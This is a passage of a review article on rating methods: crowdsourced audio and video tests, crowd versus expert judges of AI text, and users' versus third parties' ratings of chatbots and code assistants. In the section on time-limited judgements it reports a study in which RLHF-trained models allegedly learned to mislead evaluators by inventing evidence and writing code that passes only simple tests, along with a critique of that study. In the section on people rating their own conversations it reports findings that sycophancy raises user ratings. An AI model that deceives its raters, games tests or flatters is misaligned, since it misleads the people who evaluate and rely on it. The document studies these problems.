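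Repeating the training may help when people rate over several hours or days. Polzehl and colleagues made some workers retrain after 20, 40 or 60 minutes, and others only after a day. The correlation with laboratory ratings was 0.89 for the 20- and 40-minute groups, 0.88 for the 60-minute group and 0.85 for the one-day group. Polzehl and colleagues suggest retraining after 40 minutes because that group had the smallest average error, but it contained only 18 workers and its advantage over the 20-minute group was small.

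### Images and video

Naderi and Cutler (2022) adapted the approach to video by building a crowdsourced version of P.910, the ITU's laboratory standard for video tests. Their version checks the worker's hardware and network connection as well as the worker and the surroundings. For example, a slow connection can make a video freeze, and the worker might blame the system being tested.

The video standard P.910 allows for noisier ratings outside the laboratory. According to Fora Soft's guide, its 2023 edition requires at least 24 valid raters per clip in a controlled setting and 35 in an uncontrolled one. The extra raters would compensate for a standard deviation about 21 per cent higher, but not for small screens that hide fine damage to the picture.

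Comparisons of crowd and laboratory ratings have also given mixed results for pictures and sound. Polzehl and colleagues cite a study of an online video service in which crowd scores correlated with laboratory scores about as well as two laboratories' scores correlated with each other. This is a fair standard, since laboratories also differ in equipment and raters. Naderi, Zequeira Jiménez and colleagues describe earlier work that checked crowd ratings of images against a laboratory database, and successful speech tests that used the same software. But they also cite a teleconferencing study in which crowd and laboratory ratings differed significantly. People in a teleconference have to follow several voices, so results for single speech clips may not apply to teleconferences.

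Ratings of AI-generated images and video are harder to check than ratings of compressed video, where the experimenter has the original and knows that it should score near the top of the scale. A generated picture has no undamaged original, and people can reasonably disagree about whether an odd composition is a fault. Gold questions still work for obvious defects, such as a hand with seven fingers, but they cannot show whether someone is judging the lighting carefully. Passing them is therefore weaker evidence of good ratings than it is for compressed video.

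### The people whom filters remove

Fora Soft claims, on a short page about P.808, that a 2025 study discarded about 92 per cent of its participants after checking their consistency, but the page does not name the study. The company's longer guide cites two 2025 preprints on crowdsourced video tests without linking the figure to either, and its planning example assumes that 40 per cent of submissions will fail. The 92 per cent figure is therefore unverified and is not evidence of a typical discard rate.

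Other tests have lost many people at a single step. In the three-platform comparison, 133 of the 327 people who took the Amazon qualification (41 per cent) failed the hearing test. The researchers had chosen a difficult noise level, equal to the strictest of three thresholds that earlier work recommended for different languages. Some of those who failed may have had poor headphones or a noisy room. *Impact of the Number of Votes on the Reliability and Validity* gives the number of participants as 227, but only 327 is consistent with its detailed count of exclusions.

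Badly worded checks can also remove careful workers. On Microworkers, 141 of 197 people failed the attention or headphone check. Many had typed the digits they heard instead of adding them up, which showed that they had heard the audio on both sides. When the researchers accepted either kind of answer, only 48 people failed, so the original rule would have excluded 93 people for misunderstanding an instruction.

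If a share r of people fail, a researcher who needs 35 valid raters must recruit 35/(1 − r) people, which is 59 at a failure rate of 40 per cent and 438 at 92 per cent. Moderate filtering is still affordable. Naderi and colleagues estimate that a speech test costs about €15,000 in a laboratory and €2,550 with a crowd, once the platform software exists. Payments to workers and platforms were $280 to $812, so the crowd would still be much cheaper if these doubled.

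Filtering can also change whose opinions the average represents. Suppose system A leaves a faint hiss, and system B removes it but slightly muffles the voice. People wearing headphones give A 3.6 and B 3.9. People using loudspeakers don't hear the hiss and give A 4.2 and B 3.9. If 70 per cent of customers use loudspeakers and the rest use headphones, A averages 4.02 and B 3.9, but a test that admits only headphone users would rank B higher. The same problem arises when hearing tests exclude older customers, or language tests exclude people who often make calls in a second language.

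Consistency checks can also remove careful people with a minority taste, because the checks often measure how closely a person agrees with everyone else. If 80 people score a blurred video 4 and a sharp but blocky one 3, and 20 people give the opposite scores, the averages are 3.8 and 3.2. Removing the 20 as inconsistent raises the gap from 0.6 to 1.0 and makes agreement look perfect, although all 100 people may have watched carefully. Asking people to rate some clips twice would separate carelessness from a minority taste, since careful people in the minority should give the same scores both times.

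Researchers can limit the damage by letting people finish the test and applying the filters afterwards. The Microworkers test did this with people who reported hearing problems or noisy rooms. The researchers left those people's ratings out of the main analysis but could still study them later. They also didn't want workers to learn which answers would get them excluded, because workers share such information with each other.

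### Are ratings from workers' own devices more realistic?

ITU-T's *Subjective evaluation of media quality using a crowdsourcing approach* (2018) presents crowdsourcing as a way to reach diverse people in realistic environments. Naderi, Zequeira Jiménez and colleagues, however, point out that little public data exists on the people, devices and rooms involved in ordinary calls, so nobody can show that a crowd matches them better than a laboratory does.

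P.808 also removes much of the realism that crowdsourcing might offer. It specifies that raters should have normal hearing and listen in a quiet room with headphones on both ears, as they would in a laboratory. Agreement between a carefully screened crowd and a laboratory therefore mainly shows that the screening worked. A less carefully screened crowd might agree less with the laboratory but predict customers' opinions better.

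The evidence indicates that workers' own devices do more than add random noise to ratings. Noise would average out as votes accumulated, but on two of the three platforms the typical error levelled off at about 0.3 even after the straight-line correction. Naderi and Möller's results also show that poor listening conditions raise the scores of recordings with some faults and lower the scores of recordings with others. These systematic effects make ratings more realistic only if customers listen in similar conditions.

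To settle the question, researchers could ask people to rate real calls, record which devices they used, and test whether laboratory or crowd ratings better predict the ratings of those calls. People on a call talk as well as listen, which neither kind of listening test reproduces, so researchers would have to allow for that difference.

Until then, the choice of setting depends on how the ratings will be used. An engineer who improves a system in many small steps needs raters who can hear each faint hiss, because several small faults can add up to one that customers notice. That engineer should use a laboratory or a strictly screened crowd. A company choosing between two finished systems has less reason to care about a hiss that most of its customers won't hear, and should include people who listen over loudspeakers if its customers do.

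## Crowd workers and experts as raters of AI text

Equipment affects ratings of text less than ratings of speech or video, because a paragraph contains the same words on every screen, while cheap loudspeakers can hide a hiss in a recording. Ratings of text depend more on how much of the text people read, how much they know about the subject, and what they are instructed to judge.

### Early doubts about Mechanical Turk

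Researchers who needed ratings of computer-generated text used to rely heavily on Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (2021) cites estimates that the average worker there earned $2 to $5 an hour and that only 4 per cent earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Some workers evidently did not read closely. According to *COMPASS* (2022), Ippolito and colleagues (2019) hid one check question among eleven in a story-completion task, and average workers did little better than chance on it.

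Workers who did read the text could still judge its form more than its content. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites a 2021 study in which Mechanical Turk workers tended to do this. It also reports that Karpinska and colleagues (2021) needed experts, in this case English teachers, to distinguish human writing from machine writing. That finding is now mainly of historical interest, because language models write much better than they did in 2021 and recognising machine writing is a different skill from choosing the more helpful of two answers.

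### Crowd and expert ratings of empathy

Crowd workers and experts can give quite different answers to the same question about the same text. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared the two groups' ratings of 200 text conversations in which one person tried to support another who described a problem. The conversations came from four datasets with a total of 21 questions, such as how far the reply validated the other person's emotions. People wrote the replies, so the study concerns ratings of supportive writing in general rather than AI answers in particular.

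Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Large disagreements lower it more than small ones. The median was 0.33 between the crowd and the experts, and 0.58 between pairs of experts. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its detailed results have a median of 0.33.)

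The crowd's average was higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions, which is evidence of a shift. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay raters give people credit for meaning well. However, many of the questions overlap, so the 18 results are not separate pieces of evidence. Three questions concern faults, such as dismissing the partner's emotions, so a higher score on those is a harsher judgement.

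A shift lowers weighted kappa, but only a large one could explain a fall from 0.58 to 0.33. If two sets of scores have the same spread and a correlation of r, and their averages differ by d standard deviations, then

kappa = r / (1 + d²/2)

When r is 0.58, a shift of half a standard deviation lowers kappa only to 0.52. Lowering it to 0.33 would take a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations. So the crowd workers probably also gave noisier scores than the experts, or ranked the conversations differently.

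Crowd workers' ratings of individual conversations show signs of noise. Experts considered one reply dismissive because it said that everyone wishes things were different. Of four crowd workers, one thought this validated the partner's emotions, another that it encouraged the partner to say more, and a third that it showed understanding. Only the fourth thought it was dismissive. In 48 per cent of the conversations that experts rated as dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding, while no two experts disagreed in that way. Individual workers differed from the experts less often than this figure suggests. With the median of three workers per conversation, it would take only about one worker in five to produce it.

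Kumar and colleagues conclude that neither training crowd workers nor averaging their answers closes the gap with experts, but the results on training are mixed. In one of the four datasets, the workers had up to an hour of training, and one worker rated each reply. On two of its three questions, the workers agreed with the median expert (0.70 and 0.37) more closely than the experts typically agreed with each other (0.53 and 0.29). On the third, which asked whether the reply explored the partner's feelings, the workers agreed less closely (0.51) than the experts did (0.76). The comparison favors the workers because the median of three experts is a steadier standard than any one expert, but the training may well have helped.

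The experts were three of the paper's authors, and one had trained with another, so some of their agreement may come from a shared way of thinking about empathy.

### Local students and crowd workers

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked raters to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, anyone of a certain kind, or one particular person. Seven local students who had done well in linguistics classes were right 80.8 per cent of the time. On the recruitment platform Prolific, filtering for expertise in the English language did not improve accuracy. The 41 people who claimed this expertise were right 68.5 per cent of the time, and the 25 who did not were right 69.0 per cent of the time. Hartmann suspects that many people didn't take "English language" to mean linguistics.

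With so few students, their advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.104), although the published confidence interval for its size just excludes zero.

Much of the raters' error was noise that could be removed by combining their answers. The students and self-described experts were individually right about 70 per cent of the time on average, but their most common answer was right for 86.2 per cent of comments. If eleven raters each had a 70 per cent chance of being right and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 92 per cent of the time. The comments received about 13 votes on average, so noise can't account for all of the error, and raters must have tended to make mistakes on the same comments.

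One cause was the instructions, which classed words such as "everyone" and "no one" as plural. Many raters thought that a statement about everyone was about people in general, which was a separate category. The majority had been "wrong" about those comments partly because the rubric was hard to defend, and Hartmann later revised the definitions.

Selecting good crowd workers after they had rated the comments seemed to bring their accuracy close to the students'. Hartmann removed people who did badly on comments that needed extra context, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. The 20 people left, 18 of them crowd workers, averaged 78.5 per cent. Some of the improvement is luck, because Hartmann selected people on the same scores that make up the average. On 48 comments, chance alone gives a person's score a standard deviation of almost 7 percentage points.

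Neither study shows whether the place of rating matters, because the groups differed in so many other ways.

| Group | Recruitment | Preparation | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy experts | Authors of the paper | Academic work on communication | The same three people rated all four datasets |
| Empathy crowd | Online, separately for each dataset | From none to one hour of training | Different workers for each dataset, and sometimes only one per reply |
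| Pronoun students | Local linguistics classes | Good marks; two had taken a related course | Flat fee of 30 Swiss francs; spreadsheet; English mostly a second language |
| Pronoun crowd | Prolific | Self-reported expertise or none | £15 an hour; online survey; native English speakers |

To isolate the effect of place, a researcher could randomly assign students to work at home or in a supervised room, and do the same with crowd workers who live nearby. If supervision helped both groups equally, place would matter regardless of who the raters were. If it helped only the crowd workers, their lower accuracy at home would probably be due to attention rather than knowledge. This is worth testing because, in Hartmann's study, paying crowd workers £15 an hour, which is high for Prolific, did not bring them up to the students' level.

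### How much of an answer people read

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what 300 Prolific workers read while they chose the more helpful of two AI answers. The text was blurred, and workers moved the mouse over it to reveal a few words at a time. Three workers judged each of 1,000 pairs.

Workers rarely skipped the beginning of an answer but skipped more as it went on. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. Many had apparently made up their minds before the end. In about half the comparisons they reread some of the text, most often in the answer they then chose, as if to confirm the decision.

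The method probably exaggerates skipping, because uncovering text with a mouse is slow and some participants in a pilot complained about it. Pay may also have affected how much workers read. They received $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, or about $10 an hour at the recorded reading speeds, excluding time spent on the tutorial. Nobody tested whether higher pay would have made them read to the end.

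When raters skip the end of an answer, their votes understate the errors there. Suppose two answers are the same except that A has a serious error in its last paragraph. Raters who read the error choose B 90 per cent of the time, and those who miss it choose at random. If everyone reads to the end, B gets 90 per cent of the votes, and the best-fitting reward gap is 2.20. If only 40 per cent do, B gets 66 per cent and the gap is 0.66. A reward model would then learn a penalty less than a third as large as it should be, while errors in the first sentence would keep their full penalty.

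Agreement between raters would not reveal this problem, because raters who all skip the last paragraph can agree and still miss the same error there. Workers who agreed had read 58 per cent of the words on average, and workers who disagreed had read 57 per cent, not counting words that the mouse passed over very quickly. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming does not necessarily harm the ratings. A more informative test would be to place known errors at the beginning of some answers and at the end of others, and compare how often people notice them.

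Workers who disagreed read more slowly and were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers, which suggests that the choice was hard. A developer who discarded slow ratings as inattentive would therefore remove some of the most careful ones.

### Judgements under a time limit

Even people who try to check an answer may not have time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked evaluators to judge whether AI answers were correct, and paid them more for correct judgements. For questions about a long passage, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

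The evaluators judged answers from models before and after RLHF. The time limits applied to these judgements, not to the ratings used in training. For the reading questions, one reward model was trained on data from people who had worked without a time limit, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, Wen and colleagues rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, which they chose as a stand-in for human checking.

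| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval after training | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, untimed human judgements | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF had taught the models to make wrong answers more convincing, for instance by inventing evidence or writing programs that passed simple tests but were hard to read.

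Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast serious doubt on that conclusion in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and argue that major bugs may explain much of the result, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. After fixing the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. A model can still in principle gain approval by misleading raters, but this experiment is no longer good evidence that standard RLHF causes this.

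The evaluators' mistakes before RLHF don't depend on those bugs in the same way. They misjudged 41 to 43 per cent of the reading answers and 31 per cent of the programs. Random guessing would have misjudged half. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or very roughly 3,750 words. Finishing one in three minutes would mean reading about 1,250 words a minute, several times faster than most people read. The evaluators were hardly careless, since they used nearly all of their time.

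Wen and colleagues did not give a comparable group more time, so it is unclear how much of the error the time limit caused. Some readers would make mistakes even with an hour. An experiment that gave people 3, 10 or 30 minutes for the same answers would show how much accuracy a developer gains by paying for more time.

### Workers who use language models

A crowd worker can also paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. It is not well established how often raters of AI text do this. Zhang and colleagues, who collected the Community Alignment dataset of preferences between AI answers, removed annotators they suspected of using AI to write the reasons for their choices. They removed more than 350 people for repeatedly failing quality checks, but that total covers every kind of failure, so it does not show how many used AI.

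Reading people's explanations can expose copied text, but a click on "A" looks the same whether a person or a chatbot chose it. Gold questions don't help much either, because a good language model will usually answer them correctly. In Hartmann's study, the best language model judged 94.5 per cent of the comments correctly, far more than the average crowd worker. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, a language model's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for the crowd. Workers who secretly used a chatbot would therefore have looked more expert on both tasks.

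Workers who leave their answers to a language model might even improve the data for a task with correct answers, but when the task is to give preferences, the model's choices would replace the opinions the developer is paying to collect. Suppose 40 per cent of people prefer answer A, but a fifth of workers use a language model that always picks A. A then gets 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100, or 52 per cent of the votes. If the same workers had clicked at random, A would have got only 42 per cent. The raters would also agree with each other more than they should on many other pairs.

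Mouse tracking could show whether someone had at least uncovered the answers before voting, but not who made the decision, and workers might reasonably object to being watched so closely. Better pay and more interesting tasks might reduce the temptation, but these studies did not test that either.

### Rubrics and personal opinions

Low agreement with experts matters only if the developer wants the experts' opinion. Experts are few and expensive, and their criteria and preferences may differ from those of users. A housing lawyer can tell whether the deadline in the letter about the broken boiler is lawful, but has no special authority on whether the letter sounds too polite.

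The empathy study offers some support for lay raters. In one dataset, the people who had described their problems also rated how the replies made them feel. On the six questions they answered, median agreement with their ratings was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues caution that both the crowd and the people seeking support may simply have been generous. But if the crowd's and the experts' ratings both had a correlation of 0.33 with the support-seekers' ratings, the formula for kappa gives the experts an agreement of 0.11 only if their average was two standard deviations below the support-seekers'. Generosity may therefore explain part of the difference, but the effect would have to be very large to explain all of it.

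Instructions determine whether raters give their own opinion. In *CommunityBench* (2026), three experts judged which of two answers better matched a written profile of an online community, with instructions to set aside personal bias. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) gave three unpaid graduate students the same scoring rubric as its AI judges. Three people may be enough to check whether a rubric produces consistent scores, but they cannot represent the range of users' opinions.

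Zhang and colleagues instead told annotators to rely on their own preferences and ignore what the company or anyone else might value. The 3,603 annotators, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, made 233,319 comparisons and earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same countries, Zhang and colleagues found wide differences within every country in the values people preferred AI answers to express. Using a few experts with one rubric would have hidden most of that variation.

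Under a rubric, disagreement between annotators suggests that someone has misapplied the rubric or that it is unclear. When the instructions ask for personal opinions, disagreement may be what the developer needs to know about, so it can't be used to check whether annotators were careful. Zhang and colleagues instead asked annotators to explain some of their choices and had auditors judge the explanations. They also used attention tests during training, in which only one of the answers was relevant to the request. In one example, the user wanted a school essay, and the other answers were about a cruise, a recipe and a joke. An annotator could pass by reading only the first line of each answer. The instructions told annotators to read every answer carefully and scroll all the way down, but de Langis and colleagues suggest the firmer measure of asking questions about the later parts of the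 answers.

Measuring a range of opinion also takes more people than checking answers against a rubric. At least ten annotators judged the answers to 2,582 of the prompts in Community Alignment. If six of ten people prefer one answer to another, the true share who prefer it could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 83 per cent. Ten votes are therefore often too few to show which answer most people prefer, even when they show that opinion is divided. Averages over many prompts are much more precise.

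Lay raters don't necessarily resemble a product's users either. In the US part of the dataset, 42 per cent of annotators had at least started a graduate degree. People over 55 often struggled with the rating software and needed help by video call, so equipment still affected who took part, even though it did not change the text. Zhang and colleagues ran a second round of recruitment and selected subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not also balance them by education. A company whose users are mostly older or left school early would need to recruit such people separately before treating the ratings as its users' opinions.

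## Rating one's own task and rating someone else's

Paid annotators usually judge answers that someone else requested. Better instructions can make annotators more careful, but they won't learn from those instructions why that person wanted the answer.

### What the requester knows

The tenant with the broken boiler knows about the two earlier letters, and also knows that the repair has to happen this week and that the landlord ignores anything longer than half a page. An annotator could have used these details, but the request didn't include them, since people rarely write down what they take for granted.

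The tenant who asked for the letter can also eventually find out whether it worked. A thumbs-down on first reading is only a prediction that it won't work. A week later, the tenant knows whether a plumber came, though the landlord may have sent one for another reason.

Requesters are often poor judges of facts, because people tend to ask about things they don't know. If the letter cites a legal deadline that doesn't exist, the tenant will probably be pleased with it, but a housing lawyer would catch the error.

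People rating their own conversations may also reward flattery. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four chatbots about subjects they chose and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. An AI grader scored the chatbots' sycophancy (unwarranted praise and agreement) from 1 to 10. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, after adjusting for the length of the replies and three other traits. People rating someone else's conversation might be less susceptible, since the praise isn't meant for them, but the experiment had no such raters.

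### The same conversations rated by users and by others

In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), Numaya, Moriya and colleagues collected both kinds of rating for the same conversations. Thirty-nine crowd workers held 314 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, each about ten exchanges long. In half of them the worker described an emotional experience, and in the other half asked about a topic such as the piano. The workers then rated their own conversations from 1 to 5. For 96 of the conversations, three other workers read the transcript and rated it as if they had been the user.

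The third parties' average preference ratings had a rank correlation with the users' ratings of 0.14 for the emotional conversations and 0.35 for the informational ones. A correlation of 0.35 implies that, for two informational conversations picked at random, the third parties would rate the one with the happier user higher about 62 per cent of the time. For emotional conversations the figure would be about 55 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With only about 50 conversations of each kind, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

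Noise in the third parties' ratings explains part of their disagreement with the users. The third parties' agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was below 0.25 on every question. At 0.25, half the variance in an average of three ratings would be noise, and even a perfectly consistent user's ratings would correlate with that average at no more than 0.71. Removing this noise would raise the two correlations to about 0.2 and 0.5, or higher if alpha was lower. The remaining disagreement could come from noise in the users' own ratings or from things that only the users knew.

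The two groups' ratings also suggest different ways of improving a chatbot. Both groups rated how closely the chatbot's style resembled the user's. In the two kinds of conversation, the users' style ratings correlated with their own preferences at 0.75 and 0.67, while the third parties' style ratings correlated with the users' preferences at −0.19 and 0.19. A developer would conclude from the users' ratings that matching a person's style matters a great deal, and from the third parties' ratings that it hardly matters. The users' correlations are probably too high, because someone who enjoyed a conversation may rate it highly on every question.

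In one conversation about taxes, the chatbot wrote casually from the start and the user gradually became more casual. The third parties rated the similarity of style 4.33 on average, but the user rated it 2. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user remembered the early mismatch and the effort of adjusting to it, while the third parties noticed that the styles had converged.

People have similar trouble inferring what a writer feels. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 American social media users supplied 729 of their own posts and labelled the emotions in each, choosing from a list of 27 or "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these.

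| Who labelled the posts (majority vote) | Share of their labels that matched the author's | Share of the author's labels they found |
|---|---|---|
| Three people similar to the author | 38% | 29% |
| Three people different from the author | 36% | 24% |
| Five language models | 38% | 50% |

The percentages are averages over the emotions. The language models did better overall because they found more of the emotions that authors had chosen, not because their labels were more often right.

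Nobody can check the labels people gave their own posts, and Li and colleagues suspected that some were careless. Some posts were also months old, so the people who wrote them may have been reconstructing a feeling rather than reporting it. Even so, third parties did very well when a post contained words such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly when it gave few clues, as with a post introducing a pet dove that its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Annotators of AI answers probably also do better when a request includes its purpose than when it doesn't.

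Mistakes about individual people matter less to a developer who only wants to rank systems, because many of them average out. *PRISM-X* includes an example with GPT-4o as the third party. GPT-4o read each participant's four conversations and a profile of that person, then ranked the chatbots. It picked the participant's favourite 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8 per cent of the time. Yet GPT-4o's overall ranking differed from the participants' only in swapping the top two chatbots, which were nearly tied. However, if third parties share a taste that requesters don't, averaging would not remove its effect on the ranking.

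To measure how much the missing knowledge matters, researchers could ask requesters to write a few lines about their purpose, then show these notes to half the third parties. If that half agreed with the requesters more than the other half did, developers could collect the same notes from users. If not, the difference between requesters' and third parties' ratings would probably come from taste or from the experience of taking part.

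### Code suggestions for programmers' own work

Chi and colleagues built Copilot Arena, a code editor extension that collects votes from programmers as they work. As a programmer types, it shows two continuations from different models, one above the other. Pressing Tab inserts the top one, pressing Shift-Tab inserts the bottom one, and either choice counts as a vote. A programmer who likes neither keeps typing and casts no vote. Over three months, 1,642 unpaid users cast 11,604 votes on ten models, or about one vote for every 390 suggestions the extension served.

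Chatbot Arena's votes come from visitors to its public comparison site. They write their own prompts, so they aren't third-party raters either, but they may have no use for the answers after voting. The two rankings are therefore more useful for comparing ratings of real work with ratings of trial prompts than for comparing requesters' ratings with third parties' ratings.

The table gives the rank correlation between Copilot Arena's ranking and several others. The static benchmarks are fixed sets of problems that are scored automatically. The intervals are approximate and based on the assumption that the ten models are a random sample.

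| Compared with | Rank correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, coding questions | 0.62 | −0.02 to 0.90 |
| Chatbot Arena, all questions | 0.48 | −0.22 to 0.85 |
| Static benchmark with the highest correlation | 0.10 | −0.57 to 0.69 |
| Static benchmark with the lowest correlation | −0.15 | −0.71 to 0.53 |

Some benchmarks had scores for only eight or nine of the models, which makes their intervals wider still. The figures are compatible with anything from no agreement between the two sites on coding to almost perfect agreement. Even the gap between 0.62 and 0.10 could be due to chance, although all three benchmarks that Chi and colleagues tried had correlations near zero.

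Copilot Arena's own ranking is also uncertain. The top two models, DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had overlapping confidence intervals, and so did all five models ranked fourth to eighth. Reversing the order of those five would by itself lower a perfect correlation to 0.76.

A suggestion's position on the screen also affected the votes, with 86 per cent going to the top one. The extension randomised the order, so this favoured no model, but it made preferences between models look weaker. Suppose 72 per cent of votes went to the top suggestion whatever it contained, and the rest depended only on quality. The top suggestion would then win 86 per cent of the time, and a model that careful voters preferred 70 per cent of the time would win only 56 per cent. Detecting that preference would take about 13 times as many votes as it would without the bias. This is an extreme case, since people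 took a median of six seconds to choose the top suggestion, which Chi and colleagues take as evidence that they were not choosing automatically.

### What else differed between the two sites

Even a precise correlation of 0.62 would not show that working on one's own code changes people's preferences, because many other things differed.

| | Copilot Arena | Chatbot Arena, coding questions |
|---|---|---|
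| Task | Continuing code or filling a gap in it | Questions in a chat, including requests for explanations and commands |
| Prompts that contain code | All | 40% |
| Prompts that ask for a gap to be filled | Most | 2.6% |
| Prompt length that 95% of prompts stay within | 18,000 characters | 7,800 characters |
| Output | A suggestion of up to 20 lines, by default | A chat answer |
| Voters | Programmers who installed the extension | Visitors to a website |
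| If both outputs are bad | No vote | A vote for "both bad" |

The mix of tasks probably matters a lot. When Chi and colleagues compared votes on website and server code with votes on algorithm problems, the win rate changed by more than 16.6 percentage points for 14 of the 45 pairs of models. It changed that much for only 3 pairs when they compared Python with other programming languages. Some of the 14 changes must be noise, because a typical pair had only about 46 votes on algorithm problems, so few that chance could move the win rate by 14 points either way. But chance alone would be unlikely to produce so many changes.

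The systems also differed slightly between the two sites. Chat models were bad at filling gaps in code, so Chi and colleagues had them repeat some of the surrounding code, then removed the repetition from the output. On a standard test, this raised Llama 3.1 70B's success rate from 7 to 49 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 56 to 73 per cent. Copilot Arena therefore ranked each chat model together with this technique, and a different technique might have changed the order.

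Programmers were less likely to accept either suggestion after a longer wait, so the extension chose faster pairs of models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. Both suggestions appeared at the same moment, so a model did not lose votes for being slower than the other in its pair, but slow models were compared with each other less often.

A cleaner experiment would keep the outputs the same. Researchers could save pairs of suggestions, with the programmers' permission, and show them to other programmers along with the surrounding code. Any difference in the votes would then come from who was judging and why.

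### Running the output before voting

Programmers in Copilot Arena voted after a median of seven seconds, before they could run the code. Their votes therefore reflect which suggestion looked more useful, and a suggestion they accepted may still fail when they run it. Other sites let people try the result before voting.

In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a version of Chatbot Arena that runs the programs two models write. A visitor who asks for a game can play both versions, edit the code and then vote. The site waits until both programs are ready, so a faster model gains no advantage. In five months it collected more than 14,000 conversations. The ranking of ten models used 4,731 of them, excluding conversations with only one request or no running code.

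Zhuo and colleagues also recruited 15 volunteer experts, told them to vary their requests and gave them guidelines for voting. These volunteers wrote requests in order to judge the answers, not because they had a use for the programs, so they fall somewhere between users and annotators.

To test the value of running code, Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 AI judges to predict the human votes, first from the conversation and code alone, then with screenshots and other results of running the code. Thirteen became more accurate with the results. GPT-4o's accuracy in choosing between A, B and a tie rose from 54.6 to 63.8 per cent. The other two judges became less accurate, one falling from 57.3 to 46.8 per cent. Gains were largest for diagrams and games, where it is hard to tell from the code what will appear on the screen.

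*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger set of 6,858 votes, each a choice between two working websites. Visitors to Arena, which now runs Chatbot Arena's successors, had requested the websites and tried them before voting. The table shows how often the AI judge Gemini 3 Flash predicted the vote correctly. Guessing would be right half the time.

| What the AI judge received | Votes predicted correctly |
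|---|---|
| Code only | 65.6% |
| Code and a screenshot | 67.6% |
| Code, a screenshot and a recording of an AI agent using the website | 69.1% |

More than half of the improvement came from a single screenshot. A second judge, GPT 5.6 Luna, did about equally well with all three kinds of evidence, so the benefit of seeing a website in use depends partly on the judge.

The dataset may understate that benefit because it excludes websites that failed to build. Anyone who tries to run a program will notice if it doesn't start, but someone reading the code can miss the fault that stops it. The dataset also excludes people who spent less than a minute trying the websites, so its votes reflect more careful use than a quick glance.

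Neither project asked people to vote from the code alone, so neither shows how much running a program changes human votes. The AI judges' gains show only that the results of running a program contain information about those votes that the judges did not get from the code. A site could measure the effect on human votes by showing some visitors only the code and letting others run it. The difference would probably be largest for people who can't program, because they can judge a working website without reading code.

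Requesters can make up for some of their lack of expertise by trying the output, but only where faults are visible. They can see a game character fall through the floor, but they could use a shopping website for ten minutes without noticing that it stores passwords insecurely. An expert reading the code might notice at once.

Some faults appear only as a project develops. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* also followed 67 projects in which people asked AI agents to make games over several rounds of requests. The researchers used the players' complaints to identify 323 requirements that a version of a game failed to meet, and people then confirmed each fault. A third party who saw only the first version would have missed any complaint about a later one.

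### The opening reply and the whole conversation

Rating sites often ask for a vote after one reply, but people may judge a chatbot differently after talking to it for a while. In each round of *PRISM-X*, participants wrote their own opening message, sent it to four chatbots and chose a favourite from the replies. They then continued with each chatbot separately, for at least two minutes in total, before ranking the four.

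The untuned chatbot was Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it. Two others were fine-tuned versions of that model, one trained on many people's preferences and the other also adapted to the individual participant. The fourth received a written description of the participant.

| Chatbot | Chosen on the opening reply | Odds relative to untuned, opening reply | Odds relative to untuned, whole conversation |
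|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | 1.46 | 1.7 |
| Tuned to many people | 28.5% | 1.31 | 1.6 |
| Untuned | 22.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Given a description | 17.7% | 0.80 | 0.8 |

The four chatbots ranked in the same order both times, which suggests that the opening reply was enough to rank them. But the experiment does not fully separate the two stages, because the same people always judged the opening reply first, and the conversation they then ranked included that reply. Asking some participants to skip the first choice would show whether it influenced the ranking.

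The result may not apply to tasks that can start well and end badly. Participants talked about their values, a controversy, their wellbeing or anything else they liked, and the conversations usually lasted about five messages. Someone who spends an afternoon building a website with a chatbot may see problems that don't appear in the first reply.

### Tuning a model to one setting

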